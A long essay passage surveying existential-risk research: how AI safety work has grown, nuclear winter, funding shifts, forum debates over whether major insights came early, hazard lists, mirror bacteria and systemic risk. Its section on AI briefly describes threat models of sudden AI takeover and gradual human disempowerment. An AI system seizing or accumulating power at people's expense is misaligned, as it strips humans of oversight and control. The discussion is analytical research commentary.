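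The analyst listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated the staff of each, mostly from its website. This method misses academics who study safety in ordinary computer science departments, and one critic pointed out that the list omitted many Chinese groups. The method also overcounts staff at some broad institutes. The analyst listed 25 staff at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the risks from very advanced AI.

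The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is especially doubtful. Organisations founded in 2022 or earlier employ about 290 of the 489 people on the 2025 list, so either they nearly tripled in size within three years or the first estimate missed many of their staff. The 489 also include about 80 people at groups listed as advocacy organisations and 50 at the European Union's AI Office, a regulator. The estimate therefore counts advocacy and government work as well as research, so not all of the increase is in research.

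### Why these counts cannot be added to the existential-risk count

If the Observatory's 56,000 articles were added to the 1,105 documents in Jehn's review, 98% of the total would be AI safety research. A study of gender bias in hiring software would count as much as a study of famine after a nuclear war. Some papers would also be counted more than once, since the Observatory's database probably includes many of the conference papers.

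The Observatory's definition also excludes much of what existential-risk researchers write about AI. It leaves out indirect effects on society, such as AI destabilising governments, along with most policy research and arguments about what AI ought to value. Jehn's AI cluster includes a mathematical model of an arms race in which competing developers trade safety for speed. The Observatory would probably exclude such a paper because it explains why developers take risks rather than how to make a particular system safe.

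Searching the AI safety papers for words such as "extinction" would not solve the problem either, because a method for detecting deception by AI could help prevent a catastrophe even if the paper describing it never mentions one. The amount of AI research relevant to existential risk is therefore larger than Jehn's AI cluster and smaller than the Observatory's total, but nobody has measured it.

### Nuclear war has a literature of its own

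AI is prominent in existential-risk research, but other institutions pay more attention to nuclear war. Jehn and colleagues cite a study that found that 69% of the references to existential hazards in the United Nations' digital library concerned nuclear war. In their own data, nuclear war does not form a cluster, probably because nuclear researchers have kept using their own terms.

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) collects nuclear winter studies that model the whole process from fires to climate, together with selected policy papers. These publications peaked soon after the 1983 paper by Carl Sagan and his colleagues, then fell to one or two a year by 1987. They almost stopped from 1994 to 2006, mainly because the Cold War had ended. AI safety research can hardly have caused that decline, since there was very little of it then.

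Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007, when researchers modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that it could cool the world by 1.25°C for years. Other teams have since disputed the size of the effect. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory found no nuclear winter in the same scenario, largely because they assumed less fuel and weaker fires, which carried less soot into the upper atmosphere. In 2020, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found a larger effect than the Los Alamos team had, but a shorter one than some earlier models predicted.

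Interest in nuclear winter has also risen during the boom in AI safety, including among official bodies. In 2025 the US National Academies published their first comprehensive study since 1985 of the environmental effects of nuclear war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026). A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027.

Funding for nuclear research and policy work has been less secure. US government agencies paid for much of the nuclear-winter research of the 1980s, but Scouras and colleagues found that recent funding has come mainly from foundations and other private groups. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put private giving for all nuclear issues at about $47 million a year. About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, which announced in 2021 that it would leave the field and, according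 to its page *Nuclear Challenges*, made its last grants in 2022. Toma expected a new programme at Longview Philanthropy, worth about $10 million a year, to replace most of MacArthur's funding.

The total may have been nearer $30 million by 2024, according to *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024). Both totals are rough, so the size of the fall is uncertain. MacArthur's exit is also weak evidence that AI takes money from other risks, because a foundation can leave one field without entering another.

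### Pandemics, climate change and ecosystems

There seems to be no comparable series of publications or funding for engineered pandemics. Researchers introduced the term "global catastrophic biological risk" in 2017 to focus attention on the worst biological threats, but Jehn and colleagues found that much of the biotechnology cluster is about the future of the technology and only touches on catastrophe. Their pandemics cluster grew during Covid-19, but that growth is a poor guide to interest in engineered diseases.

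Climate change is well represented in the existential-risk literature, though extreme climate change is less so. Only two documents in Jehn's climate cluster addressed what would make climate change an existential risk. One classed warming of more than 3°C as catastrophic and more than 5°C as worse than catastrophic. The other used a definition broad enough to include threats to a single community. Climate scientists and economists have written a great deal about tipping points and worst cases, but mostly without using existential-risk terms. The cluster therefore mainly shows what existential-risk researchers think about climate change, and is a poor measure of how much climate scientists study catastrophe.

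The gap is widest for ecosystem collapse. Ecologists have studied it for decades, but Jehn and colleagues found only a few isolated papers that treat it as a global catastrophic risk. They find this surprising, given how likely and damaging such a collapse could be. Asteroids are also missing from their clusters, which they find easier to explain because a large impact is unlikely any time soon.

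### Has AI drawn effort away from other risks?

Todd's essay contains the best evidence that much of the growth is research on AI. In early 2024 he spoke one-to-one with more than 25 people, mostly senior managers and researchers working on catastrophic risks in and around effective altruism. They said many more people were working on AI safety, partly because existing organisations had moved staff into it. Rethink Priorities, a research group that also works on other causes, was starting an AI policy think tank. Todd's impression was that more than 60% of the resources effective altruists devoted to catastrophic risk went to AI and its consequences. Even specialists in biological risk were concentrating on how AI might affect it, while nuclear security received almost nothing from the movement.

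AI's share can rise without other subjects losing anything. Suppose donors spend $100 million on catastrophic risks, $30 million of it on AI, and AI's share then doubles to 60%. Spending on other risks rises from $70 million to $80 million if the total also doubles, but falls to $40 million if the total stays the same.

Todd reports that donors had less money in 2024 after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes. Opportunities to fund AI safety had also multiplied. A grant for AI was therefore likely to come at the expense of something else. The cuts at ALLFED are consistent with this, though one organisation's difficulties could have other causes.

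The evidence that AI has enlarged the field is stronger for researchers than for funding. Todd's contacts also described many newcomers who entered AI safety after it became prominent. At the three conferences, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a visible link to a safety organisation or one of its funders. By 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text had one. The check misses some links, but most of the growth evidently came from machine-learning researchers outside the dedicated organisations. Few of them would otherwise have studied other risks, such as volcanoes or crop failures.

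Money attracted by one risk can also pay for research on another. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruist causes, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference safety papers. It also paid for Jehn's review and for much of the recent work on how a nuclear war would affect oceans, harvests and the economy.

AI has probably brought in far more researchers than it has taken from other risks, but it competes with those risks for a small pool of donors. Jehn's series ends in 2023, too early to show much of that competition's effect, because papers usually appear a year or more after the grant that funds them.

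## The case that the major ideas were found early

Some people in and around existential-risk research accept that the number of papers has risen, but think the pioneers had already found the most important ideas, such as which kinds of risk are largest and why preventing them matters so much. They have argued this mainly on the Effective Altruism Forum, and most of them admire the early work.

### Daniel's question

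In *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research found since 2015?* (August 2020), Max Daniel asked forum members for insights that met two conditions. Macrostrategy is research on which large-scale considerations should guide efforts to improve the long-run future, and global priorities research is the study of how to do the most good.

An insight counted only if it was major and somebody had first found it since 2015. Older insights that had become better known did not count. Daniel did not define "major", but he gave three examples from before 2015: longtermism itself, the claim that human activity is more likely than nature to cause human extinction, and the claim that AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with results that may fall well short of the best possible unless people steer them. He explained later in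 the discussion that longtermists who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution have in mind an economy that doubles in a month instead of a decade.

He called the "unilateralist's curse" a borderline case. The curse is that when any member of a group can act alone, somebody will probably take a harmful action by mistake, even if everyone means well. Suppose ten laboratories each discover how to make a dangerous virus and decide separately whether to publish. If nine decide against it but one underestimates the danger and publishes, the method becomes public. His standard was very high if he considered an idea this general only borderline.

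The question was also narrow. Daniel said he would probably exclude ideas about how to make AI systems safe, because he was asking about priorities at the highest level. That leaves out most AI safety research, which has grown quickly, so the replies cover only part of existential-risk research.

### The verdict that nothing qualified

Tobias Baumann, who studies how to reduce suffering in the long-run future, replied that no insight since 2015 was both novel and major by Daniel's standard. Daniel largely agreed in his own answer in November. In December the philosopher Stefan Schubert wrote that there had been few major insights recently, but he saw this as a compliment to the pioneers, whose research was good enough to find most of them quickly.

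Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, thought the term "major insights" was loaded. She said early arguments had caused large swings in which causes effective altruists prioritized, partly because the question was new. She expected fewer such swings in future but did not think this meant progress had stopped.

Not everyone agreed. Lukas Gloor proposed several candidates, and his reply scored 44 in readers' votes, against 41 for Baumann's. Daniel also reviewed ten suggestions he had received privately. He thought most were old, obvious or refinements of earlier work, but found a few plausible.

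Those who answered "none" still valued much of the work done since 2015. Baumann and Daniel named the same three developments:

- **Patient philanthropy.** Researchers had worked out in more detail when donors should invest their money and give it away later. Baumann noted that the idea was old, and that Benjamin Franklin had arguably put it into practice in 1790.
- **A wider range of causes.** Effective altruists had begun to consider problems such as malevolent political leaders, the welfare of invertebrates and the governance of space.
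- **More varied views of AI.** In 2015 many longtermists had concentrated on one scenario, in which a superintelligent machine with badly specified goals rapidly takes over. By 2020 they were also debating how fast AI would improve, whether it would act as a single agent, and whether developers were likely to make it safe without special effort.

Baumann thought the change in views of AI counted as major, but it was not a single insight, and many of the criticisms behind it predated 2015. He also argued that spreading an idea is an achievement in itself, since an idea mentioned once in an obscure place has no effect until enough people know about it.

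Daniel valued the research somewhat less because it lacked major insights, though he conceded that his bar might be unreasonable for any field. He also thought the lack was a reason to work differently. Early effective altruists had often made progress through one person's striking idea, and he wanted the movement to become more like academic science, with specialists who each answer a small part of a large question. He preferred ten thorough studies of narrow questions to ten shallow attempts at the large one, even if eight of the narrow studies proved useless. He gave the example of Leopold Aschenbrenner's paper on economic growth and existential risk, which had hardly changed his mind about whether faster growth is good, but he expected to learn a lot from 10 to 100 papers like it.

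The thread records the opinions of about twenty interested people, who were judging very recent work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a participant, pointed out that people often take several years to recognise an insight as major, so an idea from 2018 might have looked minor in 2020. Daniel himself cited research on "sleeping beauties", papers that other scientists overlook for decades, such as a 1958 paper on artificial neural networks. A survey taken only five years after the cut-off was bound to miss some ideas that people would later consider important.

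### One book, thirty essays

Five years later, forum member OscarD (2025) applied a similar standard to *Essays on Longtermism*, an academic collection of thirty essays and an introduction, in *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?*. OscarD asked readers to imagine a junior adviser to the head of a large organisation sympathetic to longtermism, who must read the book and pick out new insights that could significantly change what the organisation does. To pass, an essay has to make a claim that would matter a great deal if true, and support it with interesting arguments. It need not recommend an action, as long as the idea is important enough to deserve further research with a practical aim.

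No essay passed, though seven earned an honourable mention. OscarD sorted all thirty essays into three categories, and the totals are in the short reviews at the end of the post.

| OscarD's category | Why the essays failed | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Great ideas rehashed | They update arguments that the authors or others had already published | 4 |
| Different worldviews | They rest on moral or factual assumptions that OscarD does not share | 12 |
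| Academic curiosities | They share OscarD's assumptions but give decision-makers little to use | 14 |

These totals only weakly support the idea that new ideas have run out. Only the four essays in the smallest category failed simply because their ideas were old. The twelve with a different worldview may contain new ideas that OscarD did not find useful. For example, OscarD agreed with nearly everything in an essay on falling birth rates, but gave the problem low priority on the grounds that advanced AI is likely to arrive first. A reader who expects slower progress in AI might have rated the essay a pass.

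Some of the academic curiosities also failed for reasons unrelated to novelty. One essay proposes a series of citizens' assemblies representing future generations, each of which decides how much to reward the one before it. OscarD called this clever and wanted to see more work on it, but thought no government was likely to try it soon and that the assemblies would learn to reward one another generously. Other essays in this category did seem unoriginal to OscarD, including one on ethics in an infinite universe. The review therefore mainly measures how useful the book is to people who already hold a particular set of beliefs. OscarD also read only parts of some essays.

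OscarD listed about a dozen ideas that would meet the bar, to show that it was not impossibly high. They include longtermism and existential risk, early work on digital minds (computer programs whose welfare might matter morally), and "cluelessness", the problem that nobody can foresee most of the long-run effects of an action. The list also includes the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could make civilisation so easy to destroy that ordinary policing and diplomacy would not be enough to protect it. Bostrom published this idea in 2019, which weakens the view that the major ideas all came early.

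OscarD warned that one book is only a small piece of evidence, particularly if its editors weren't looking for new ideas. A proper test would compare many works from different years and different kinds of publication. OscarD thought the most likely explanation for the result was that such books exist to win academic standing for a new subject, so that young scholars can build careers in it.

A commenter who signs as "cb" made the same point. This commenter already believed that longtermist ideas had become harder to find, and said the book had barely affected that belief. It is hard to produce an argument that is new, plausible and important, and harder to produce one that also meets academic standards. This explanation is persuasive, and it means the book would probably contain few major new ideas whether or not they were running out elsewhere.

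Another commenter, Jakob Lohmar, objected to the emphasis on novelty. He said that many of the essays test whether longtermism is true, and that without such work the field would have plenty of ideas but no way to tell the good from the bad. He added that philosophers can publish a mediocre new idea more easily than a good objection. If he is right, academic publishing encourages new ideas, but not necessarily the important and useful ones that OscarD wanted.

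The dispute matters to donors because, if longtermist ideas are becoming harder to find, each grant for longtermist philosophy buys less than it used to. OscarD thought this was a reason to spend less, but that cutting funding on the present evidence would be hasty. OscarD would keep funding some of this research even after decades without a breakthrough, because a single new consideration could matter so much.

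### Three lists of hazards

Readers can roughly test this claim by comparing lists of hazards from different years. Bostrom's 2002 paper and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) are natural choices because both authors tried to cover the whole range. *A Horizon Scan of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Dal Prá and colleagues, 2024) provides a more recent list, which Jehn summarises in *What could go wrong?* (2025). The 32 scientists who took part in the scan, including Jehn, proposed 96 issues that they thought others were overlooking, and kept the 15 that most of them considered most important.

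Bostrom ranked eleven possible causes of sudden extinction by how likely he thought they were, though he offered the order only as a starting point for discussion. Ord estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within the next century.

| Hazard | Bostrom's rank, 2002 | Ord's estimate, 2020 | Dal Prá and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with harmful goals | 4th | 1 in 10 | Not listed, though other dangers from AI are |
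| Engineered disease | 5th | 1 in 30 | Biological weapons designed with AI |
| Nuclear war | 2nd | 1 in 1,000 | AI in nuclear weapons systems |
| Climate change | 11th | 1 in 1,000 | Several effects, including extreme heat |
| Natural disease | 9th | 1 in 10,000 | Not listed |
| Supervolcanoes | Left out as too unlikely | 1 in 10,000 | Not listed |
| Asteroids and comets | 10th | 1 in 1,000,000 | Not listed |
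| Nanotechnology | 1st (misuse) and 6th (accident) | No separate estimate | Not listed |
| Shutdown of a simulation we live in | 3rd | No separate estimate | Not listed |

Ord added very little that was new. His list includes supervolcanoes and exploding stars, which Bostrom had considered but left out of his ranking because he thought them too unlikely to end humanity. Ord also discusses environmental damage and a worldwide authoritarian regime, both of which Bostrom had included among the disasters that could permanently hold humanity back without killing everyone.

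The ranking of the hazards changed far more than the list itself. Among the hazards in the table, AI rose from fourth place to first and engineered disease from fifth to second. Bostrom ranked asteroids but did not think supervolcanoes worth ranking, whereas Ord considers a supervolcano a hundred times more dangerous than an asteroid.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of machines on the scale of molecules, fell the furthest. Bostrom's greatest fear was that somebody would deliberately release tiny self-copying robots that consume or poison all life. In 2008, nanotechnology was still near the top of a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, which the encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk* reproduces. Ord discusses it only briefly, but *Extinction of the human species* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) still includes it as an example of a dangerous future technology.

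The horizon scan looks much more original. Only about four of its fifteen issues develop a hazard from Bostrom's paper, such as governments using surveillance to make their power permanent. The others include satellite collisions that make low orbits unusable, the loss of a few ports or other hubs that world trade depends on, and governments too weak or indebted to respond to a disaster. Another is "termination shock", the rapid warming that would follow if countries cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and then suddenly stopped.

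Much of this difference comes from how Dal Prá and colleagues made their list. They asked for overlooked issues, so the absence of asteroids does not mean that concern about them ended. They were also looking for global catastrophes, a lower standard than Bostrom's, and many of their issues are weaknesses that would make a disaster worse rather than events that would start one. Their list is better evidence of a move towards systems-based research than of many newly discovered hazards.

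Lists of the best-known hazards have changed least. According to Jehn, Rumtin Sepasspour's 2023 review of 31 books and seven reports found that they most often mention AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanoes. All eight appear in Bostrom's 2002 paper, although he dismissed supervolcanoes. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and the use of AI in military decisions. Only the last is missing from Bostrom's paper. The claim that the major ideas came early is therefore largely right about hazards.

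### What a list of hazards leaves out

A list of existential risks can stay the same while researchers develop new ideas about what causes these disasters or how to prevent them. Lists from 1970 and 1990 would both include nuclear war, but they would not show that the idea of nuclear winter had appeared in between and changed scientists' understanding of how such a war could kill people in countries that were not bombed.

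The dangers listed under AI have changed in similar ways. In his 2002 ranking, Bostrom gave AI a single paragraph, about a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. The scientists in the horizon scan described different dangers, such as military systems that leave people too little time to stop a nuclear launch. These dangers have different causes, and a method that prevents one may do nothing about the other.

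Lists of hazards do not include remedies. The two 2015 papers behind most later research on food security added no hazard to any list, and neither did the unilateralist's curse or longtermism, which Daniel counted as a major insight.

A list can also change without anyone having a new idea. People suggested to Daniel, for example, that nanotechnology is not a major existential risk after all. He wasn't certain that this was true, or whether researchers had discovered it or just lost interest as AI became more prominent.

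Bostrom did not think his list was complete. He listed "something unforeseen" seventh, and wrote that it would be foolish to be confident that people had already imagined every significant risk. Including that entry was sensible, but a determined defender of the early list could use it to claim that the list covered any later discovery.

### When did the slowdown begin?

The documented versions of the claim place the slowdown in the mid-2010s or later. Daniel and Baumann discussed the years after 2015. Schubert wrote in 2020 only that there had been few major insights "recently". The commenter cb wrote in 2025 that ideas were harder to find than in about 2017. People responding to the review by Jehn and colleagues in 2025 feared a different decline, in money and future research on risks other than AI.

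Nobody appears to have argued in print that the slowdown began in the early 2000s. The Russian writer Alexey Turchin, who has followed the field since its early years, could plausibly have made the argument, but there is no record that he did. His book *Structure of the global catastrophe* (Turchin, 2008) surveyed the risks of human extinction in the twenty-first century six years after Bostrom's paper. The book is evidence that people still thought the subject needed surveys, but it doesn't show whether many new ideas remained to be found.

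There is still a case for the earlier date. Two of Daniel's three examples of major insights were already in Bostrom's 2002 paper, at least in outline. Bostrom argued that the greatest risks of the next couple of centuries would come from advanced civilisation itself, and that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals might destroy humanity. The comparison of hazard lists also supports the earlier date. However, the unilateralist's curse and several of the ideas on OscarD's list came later.

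Daniel's thread cannot show when the last major insight came, because he chose 2015 as the starting point of his question. "None since 2015" would be a correct answer whether that insight came in 2003 or 2014.

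## The case that new ideas have kept appearing

The best argument against the claim that nothing major has appeared since 2015 is that researchers have kept having new ideas, even if the list of hazards has hardly changed. Early researchers mostly asked what could destroy humanity and why that would matter so much, while later ones have more often asked how a disaster would unfold and what people could do about it.

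Nuclear war illustrates the different kinds of new idea. The war itself was a new hazard in 1945, nuclear winter was a new causal mechanism, and a workable plan to feed people through a nuclear winter would be a new remedy. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit made a moral argument that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations.

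### Mirror life

Mirror life is the clearest recent candidate for a new hazard. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it cannot reverse all the molecules at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

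In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They pointed out that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The immune system clears the ordinary bacteria that often get through tiny breaks in the skin or gut, but mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using many nutrients, but common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, so mirror versions might too. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections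 in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

The evidence is indirect because nobody has made a mirror cell, but experiments show that mirror proteins often fail to trigger antibodies. The scientists thought the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. They did not want to restrict research on individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs.

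Adamala and colleagues acknowledge that the idea was not entirely new. Chemists at Purdue University remarked in 1992 that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a 2026 article by the journalist Stephen Ornes. *Biological risk from the mirror world* recounts that when *Wired* asked the geneticist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, his first answer was reassuring. Church later signed the 2024 warning.

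The 2024 group was therefore not the first to recognize the danger, but the earlier remarks had achieved little. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In the same year, Ornes reports, Open Philanthropy began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biological threats, including mirror life. The later analysis, supported by a 299-page technical report, explained how an escape could lead to catastrophe. It also persuaded people who had reasons to resist it, as several of the scientists had once hoped to create mirror organisms themselves, according to the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

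Work published in 2026 has mostly developed the warning about mirror life. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on it. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States start early on laws and treaties because they take years to agree on.

### Vulnerability, exposure and systemic risk

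Researchers in the third, systems-based wave proposed new mechanisms rather than new hazards. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, objected that the field paid too much attention to single, spectacular events. They proposed a formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Taken literally, the formula implies that halving a vulnerability halves the risk from every hazard that exploits it. A government could then reduce several risks at once without knowing which disaster will come first. Nobody has measured the three factors, so the formula cannot produce a probability. The paper makes an exception for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes this region of space uninhabitable, because no amount of resilience would help.

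They then sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others exist because nobody has built a defence, such as asteroid deflection, or because people have built something fragile, such as a world food supply that depends on a few staple crops. Governments maintain some vulnerabilities deliberately. For example, keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack strengthens a country's deterrent but makes an accidental war more likely. Law and policy can do a great deal to change launch procedures, though little about the need for air.

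Also in 2018, *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, divided each disaster into a vital system that fails, a way for that failure to spread globally, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. In its asteroid scenario, nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the food system fails for lack of sunlight. The scheme separates cases that a list of hazards would combine. For example, a pandemic might start because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases or because a virus escaped from a laboratory, and the two causes require different preventive measures.

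Disaster researchers would recognize most of these ideas. Liu and colleagues borrowed their formula from disaster studies, and Avin and colleagues drew on the Sendai Framework, a disaster-reduction agreement that 187 United Nations members adopted in 2015. The objection that these papers rename older ideas is therefore strong for the concepts themselves, but applying them to human extinction was new. It gave existential-risk researchers reasons to study crops, trade and institutions, which they had mostly left to others.

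*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) argues that the connected world economy and society create much of the danger, including most of the worst hazards. It emphasises amplification, in which a shock does far more damage than its direct effects. When a container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, for example, the lost trade cost billions of dollars. The paper also describes latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. Survivors of a global collapse, for instance, might be unable to industrialise again because earlier generations had burned the easily reached coal and oil.

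Their most useful point is that a more connected world could have fewer small disasters but a higher chance of an enormous one. Tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall makes each less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade can similarly make up for one country's bad harvest, but it can also spread the effects of a very large failure. If this is right, a long run without serious trouble is poor evidence that such a world is safe.

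This paper has the weakest claim to novelty of the works discussed here. Arnscheidt and colleagues present it as a synthesis and name the concepts they combine, including "systemic risk", which was in use by 2003, and "polycrisis", which they trace to 1999. The ladders also come from earlier work, a 2020 paper by other researchers. The synthesis is still useful, because research on cascading failures had mostly covered smaller disasters, while research on global catastrophes had mostly covered hazards one at a time.

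### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers inventions that nobody has made yet. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

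Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. Governments could have closed every physics department, but somebody would have rediscovered or leaked the method, and governments could not have confiscated all the glass. Sooner or later a few people would have started destroying cities.

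Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

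If the hypothesis is true, banning dangerous technologies one at a time will not be enough, because governments may have only days to react to the next one. Bostrom sees this as a reason for much more effective policing and global governance, but not a conclusive one, because a tyrant could also use a surveillance system strong enough to stop every terrorist.

The underlying fear is older than the paper. Szilard asked colleagues not to publish research on chain reactions. In 2018 Avin and colleagues warned that someone might release a home-made pathogen as more people gained access to designs and home biology equipment. But each of these warnings was about one technology, while the paper's claim covers any civilisation that cannot fully control its members, so the charge that it merely renamed an old idea is only moderately strong.

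A more serious weakness is that the hypothesis sets no date by which the dangerous invention must appear, so it is hard to see what could disprove it. Bostrom treats its truth as an open question and mainly claims the concept is useful.

### Gradual loss of control to AI

Many accounts of existential risk from AI describe a sudden takeover by a very capable machine. Toby Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts this "decisive" risk with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms from AI build up until they pass a critical threshold. Most researchers class these harms as ethical or social problems. For example, automated propaganda might destroy trust in elections while AI-assisted cyberattacks make banks and power grids unreliable. A war or pandemic that society would otherwise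 have survived might then cause a collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes another slow path. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have some reason to treat people well. If AI systems could do all the work, companies and governments could prosper while neglecting human needs, and people would have less and less power to object. This could happen without hostile machines or any single breakthrough.

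Gradual loss of control would need different remedies from a sudden takeover. A method that made every AI system obey its owner could prevent a machine rebellion, but it would not stop owners from replacing their workers with AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control as a separate risk category. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

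*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios, calls them part of a new class but points out that both assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, since mass unemployment, for instance, could cause enough unrest to slow AI development.

The general idea of a slow catastrophe has a long history in the field. Bostrom's 2002 paper included a category he called "whimpers", in which civilisation survives but gradually loses what people value. In 2018 Liu and colleagues suggested that unemployment, propaganda and cyberattacks caused by AI might together leave humanity less able to deal with existential risks, an argument close to Kasirzadeh's. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of human control in 2019. *Gradual Disempowerment* also says it generalises earlier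 research on how AI affects particular parts of society.

These precedents make the reply strong against Kasirzadeh's general distinction. The reply is weaker against Kulveit and his colleagues, who explain why the economy, the state and culture might all stop serving people at once, and why trouble in one would make the others harder to repair.

### Feeding people without sunlight

In 2015 David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce published work on how to feed everyone if a catastrophe blocked the sun for years. Existing grain stocks would last only months, so the pair looked for foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood. Researchers have since studied other options, including seaweed.

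Most earlier work on nuclear winter had led to arguments for preventing nuclear war. This research was about whether mass starvation would be inevitable if prevention failed.

The classification by Avin and colleagues makes the value of such a remedy easier to see. The same emergency foods could help after an asteroid impact, a giant eruption or a nuclear war. Ord puts the risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in 1,000,000, but adding his estimates for supervolcanoes and nuclear war raises the total to about 1 in 900. Emergency food could prevent only part of that risk, because a nuclear war might destroy civilisation in other ways. Even so, a remedy that looks wasteful for one hazard may be worthwhile for three, though Avin and colleagues add that cost and effectiveness still matter.

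The plan's parts are old, but that is a weak objection to calling the plan new. People have stored food against famine since ancient times, mushrooms and seaweed are traditional foods, and the Future of Humanity Institute had linked the three disasters by 2008. Still, knowing that mushrooms grow in the dark is very different from having a plan to keep billions of people alive. The date is a bigger problem for using this example against Max Daniel, because he asked about insights found after 2015 and the plan is older than that.

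### Other ways to affect the long-run future

The main new moral argument from 2026 concerns what people should do if they care about the distant future. Bostrom has recommended that people acting for the good of everyone maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, a rule called Maxipok. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this rule can lead to harmful decisions.

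Suppose that terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone on Earth, and that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. The same government would be authoritarian and would make civilisation 5% worse for the rest of time. Maxipok recommends the government. Forethought disagrees, and divides the effect of any action *x* into two parts:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

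Here P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if one is avoided, and *b* stands for a baseline in which the person does nothing useful. The expression before the plus sign measures the benefit of making a catastrophe less likely, and the rest measures the benefit of making the future better if no catastrophe happens. If a future without the world government is worth 100, preventing extinction adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 and making the future worse subtracts 1 × (100 − 95) = 5, so the government's overall effect is −4.

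Maxipok would still be a good guide if almost every possible future were either excellent or nearly worthless, because then only the chance of getting an excellent one would matter. One reason to expect this is that any civilisation that survives might eventually work out what is good and pursue it. Forethought replies that a dictator could learn what is good and not care. Another reason is that value might have an upper limit which most surviving civilisations would approach. That limit would have to be low enough for most futures to come close to it, but high enough that the present world has not. Suffering seems to have no such limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously.

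The third reason is that the best use of resources might be a thousand times better than ordinary uses, so a future without it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. Forethought is undecided about this claim but does not think it justifies Maxipok. If different groups divide up the resources of space and only some use them in the best way, the future could have any value between almost nothing and the maximum.

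The practical conclusion is that people who care about the long-run future should also try to influence decisions that may become permanent, such as who controls advanced AI, what rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space. For example, treaties could require governments to renew them at intervals.

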